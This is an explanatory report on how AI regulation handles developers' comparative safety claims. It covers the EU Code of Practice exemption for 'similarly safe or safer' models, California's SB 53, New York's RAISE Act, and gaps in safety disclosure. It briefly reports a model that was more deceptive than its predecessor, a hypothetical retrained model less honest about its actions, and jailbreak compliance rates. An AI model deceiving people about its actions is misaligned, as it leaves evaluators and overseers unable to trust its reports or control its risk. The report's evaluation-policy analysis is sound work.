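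Governments can still stop a release by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic had judged that the model's safeguards made general release possible.

### The EU rule for models "similarly safe or safer"

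The EU has gone furthest in turning a comparative safety claim into a legal test. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models must normally use independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a given risk, the developer can skip this step and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release for research on that risk.

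An older model can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the Code came out or has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. This makes the rule hard to use for comparisons with other models on the market, because a developer rarely knows that much about a rival's closed model.

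The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't significantly increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

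The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

In a hypothetical minor update, a developer retrains its model to write shorter answers, and the model's virology score falls from 60.4% to 60.1%. In a hypothetical major update, the developer releases a larger model that scores 72% and can run biological design software for days without supervision.

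| Condition | Minor update | Major update |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different route to harm | Met | Probably not met, because the model can do long unsupervised design work |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Met | Not met, because the score rose by almost 12 points |
| No known difference that could increase the risk | Met for biology if the safeguards are unchanged | Not met |

Of the two updates, only the minor one would qualify for biological risk. But the developer has to apply the rule separately to each risk. The same retraining could have made the minor update less honest about its actions, and then it would not qualify for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, so it would have failed the third condition for loss of control regardless of its benchmark scores.

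If both models score 98% on an old virology benchmark, the new model meets the second condition even if it is far more capable, because both scores are too close to the maximum to reveal the difference. Only the other two conditions could then disqualify the new model, and both depend on what the developer foresees or knows. Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

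The rule gives some protection against drift. Read strictly, it prevents a model that skipped part of the assessment from serving as the next reference, because that model has not completed the full process. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped. Such a rule could have mattered for Opus 5, because Anthropic had compared it with Fable 5 shortly before raising Fable 5's risk rating from "very low" to "low". That change need not make a risk unacceptable, however, so Fable 5 might have kept its status. The weak point is the exemption for models already on the market in July 2025. A developer can compare a new model with one of these without having assessed the older model under the Code. The exemption resembles the FDA's treatment of medical devices sold before 1976.

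### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by reporting that there was none.

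SB 53 sets no test for a claim that a model adds no significant risk, and it doesn't require developers to name a baseline or a margin. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can get substantially similar information from a public source "other than a foundation model". This comparison is close to a pre-AI baseline, since a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, though, and most of the uplift that worries evaluators comes from a model's ability to select information, correct mistakes and adapt advice to a particular problem.

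The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition could cover a comparison that a developer knew was misleading, such as calling two models equally safe after a test far too small to detect a difference. It would be harder to apply to a developer that published the sample size and let readers draw the wrong conclusion. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and explain them as far as they can.

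New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard concerned absolute risk, so a developer could not have met it merely by showing that its model was no riskier than the last one. Hochul and the legislature agreed to replace most of the text with rules modelled on California's. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Like California's law, it has no special rule for comparative claims.

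*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The report finds that important implementation choices are still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

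For comparative claims, the level of detail California expects in a developer's framework may matter most. If the state accepts a promise only to consider "marginal risk", the developer can choose a new baseline for each model and still follow its framework. A change would be visible if the state expected the framework to name the baseline. Verification also needs people who don't work for the companies, and the field is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

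### How much developers disclose

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. For risk assessment, which covers internal and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute put OpenAI first in this category for its broad set of evaluations and use of varied outside testers.

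These grades average the opinions of seven experts, who chose their own weights, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The averages also depend on what companies disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test.

The figures for Chinese developers are more concrete. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

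| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matching result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine are among the 31. The remaining 13 releases had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The total goes back to 2021, so it probably includes many models too weak to need tests for catastrophic risk. The companies may also have tested others privately. A count limited to each company's best recent models would be more informative about current risk.

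Missing disclosure affects other developers because they need a rival's figure to compare their own models with the market. In the earlier hypothetical example, novices succeeded 24% of the time with the new model and 22% with the best rival model, so the new model added 2 points. If the rival has published nothing and its true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the new model could add 14 points or none. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to assume the higher figure.

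This problem gets worse when many rivals publish little about their models. Suppose nine companies each have an untested model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of being as dangerous as the new one. The chance that at least one is that dangerous is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. A developer could then say that someone else probably already offers the same dangerous help, without knowing of a single model that does. This argument becomes easier to make as rivals publish less.

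Outsiders can do some of the evaluation themselves when a model's weights are public. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. A developer could run similar tests on any open-weight rival before claiming that its own model adds little risk beyond that rival's. If the rival's model is closed, the developer can test only the public version and can't see what the rival's staff or vetted partners can do without the safeguards.
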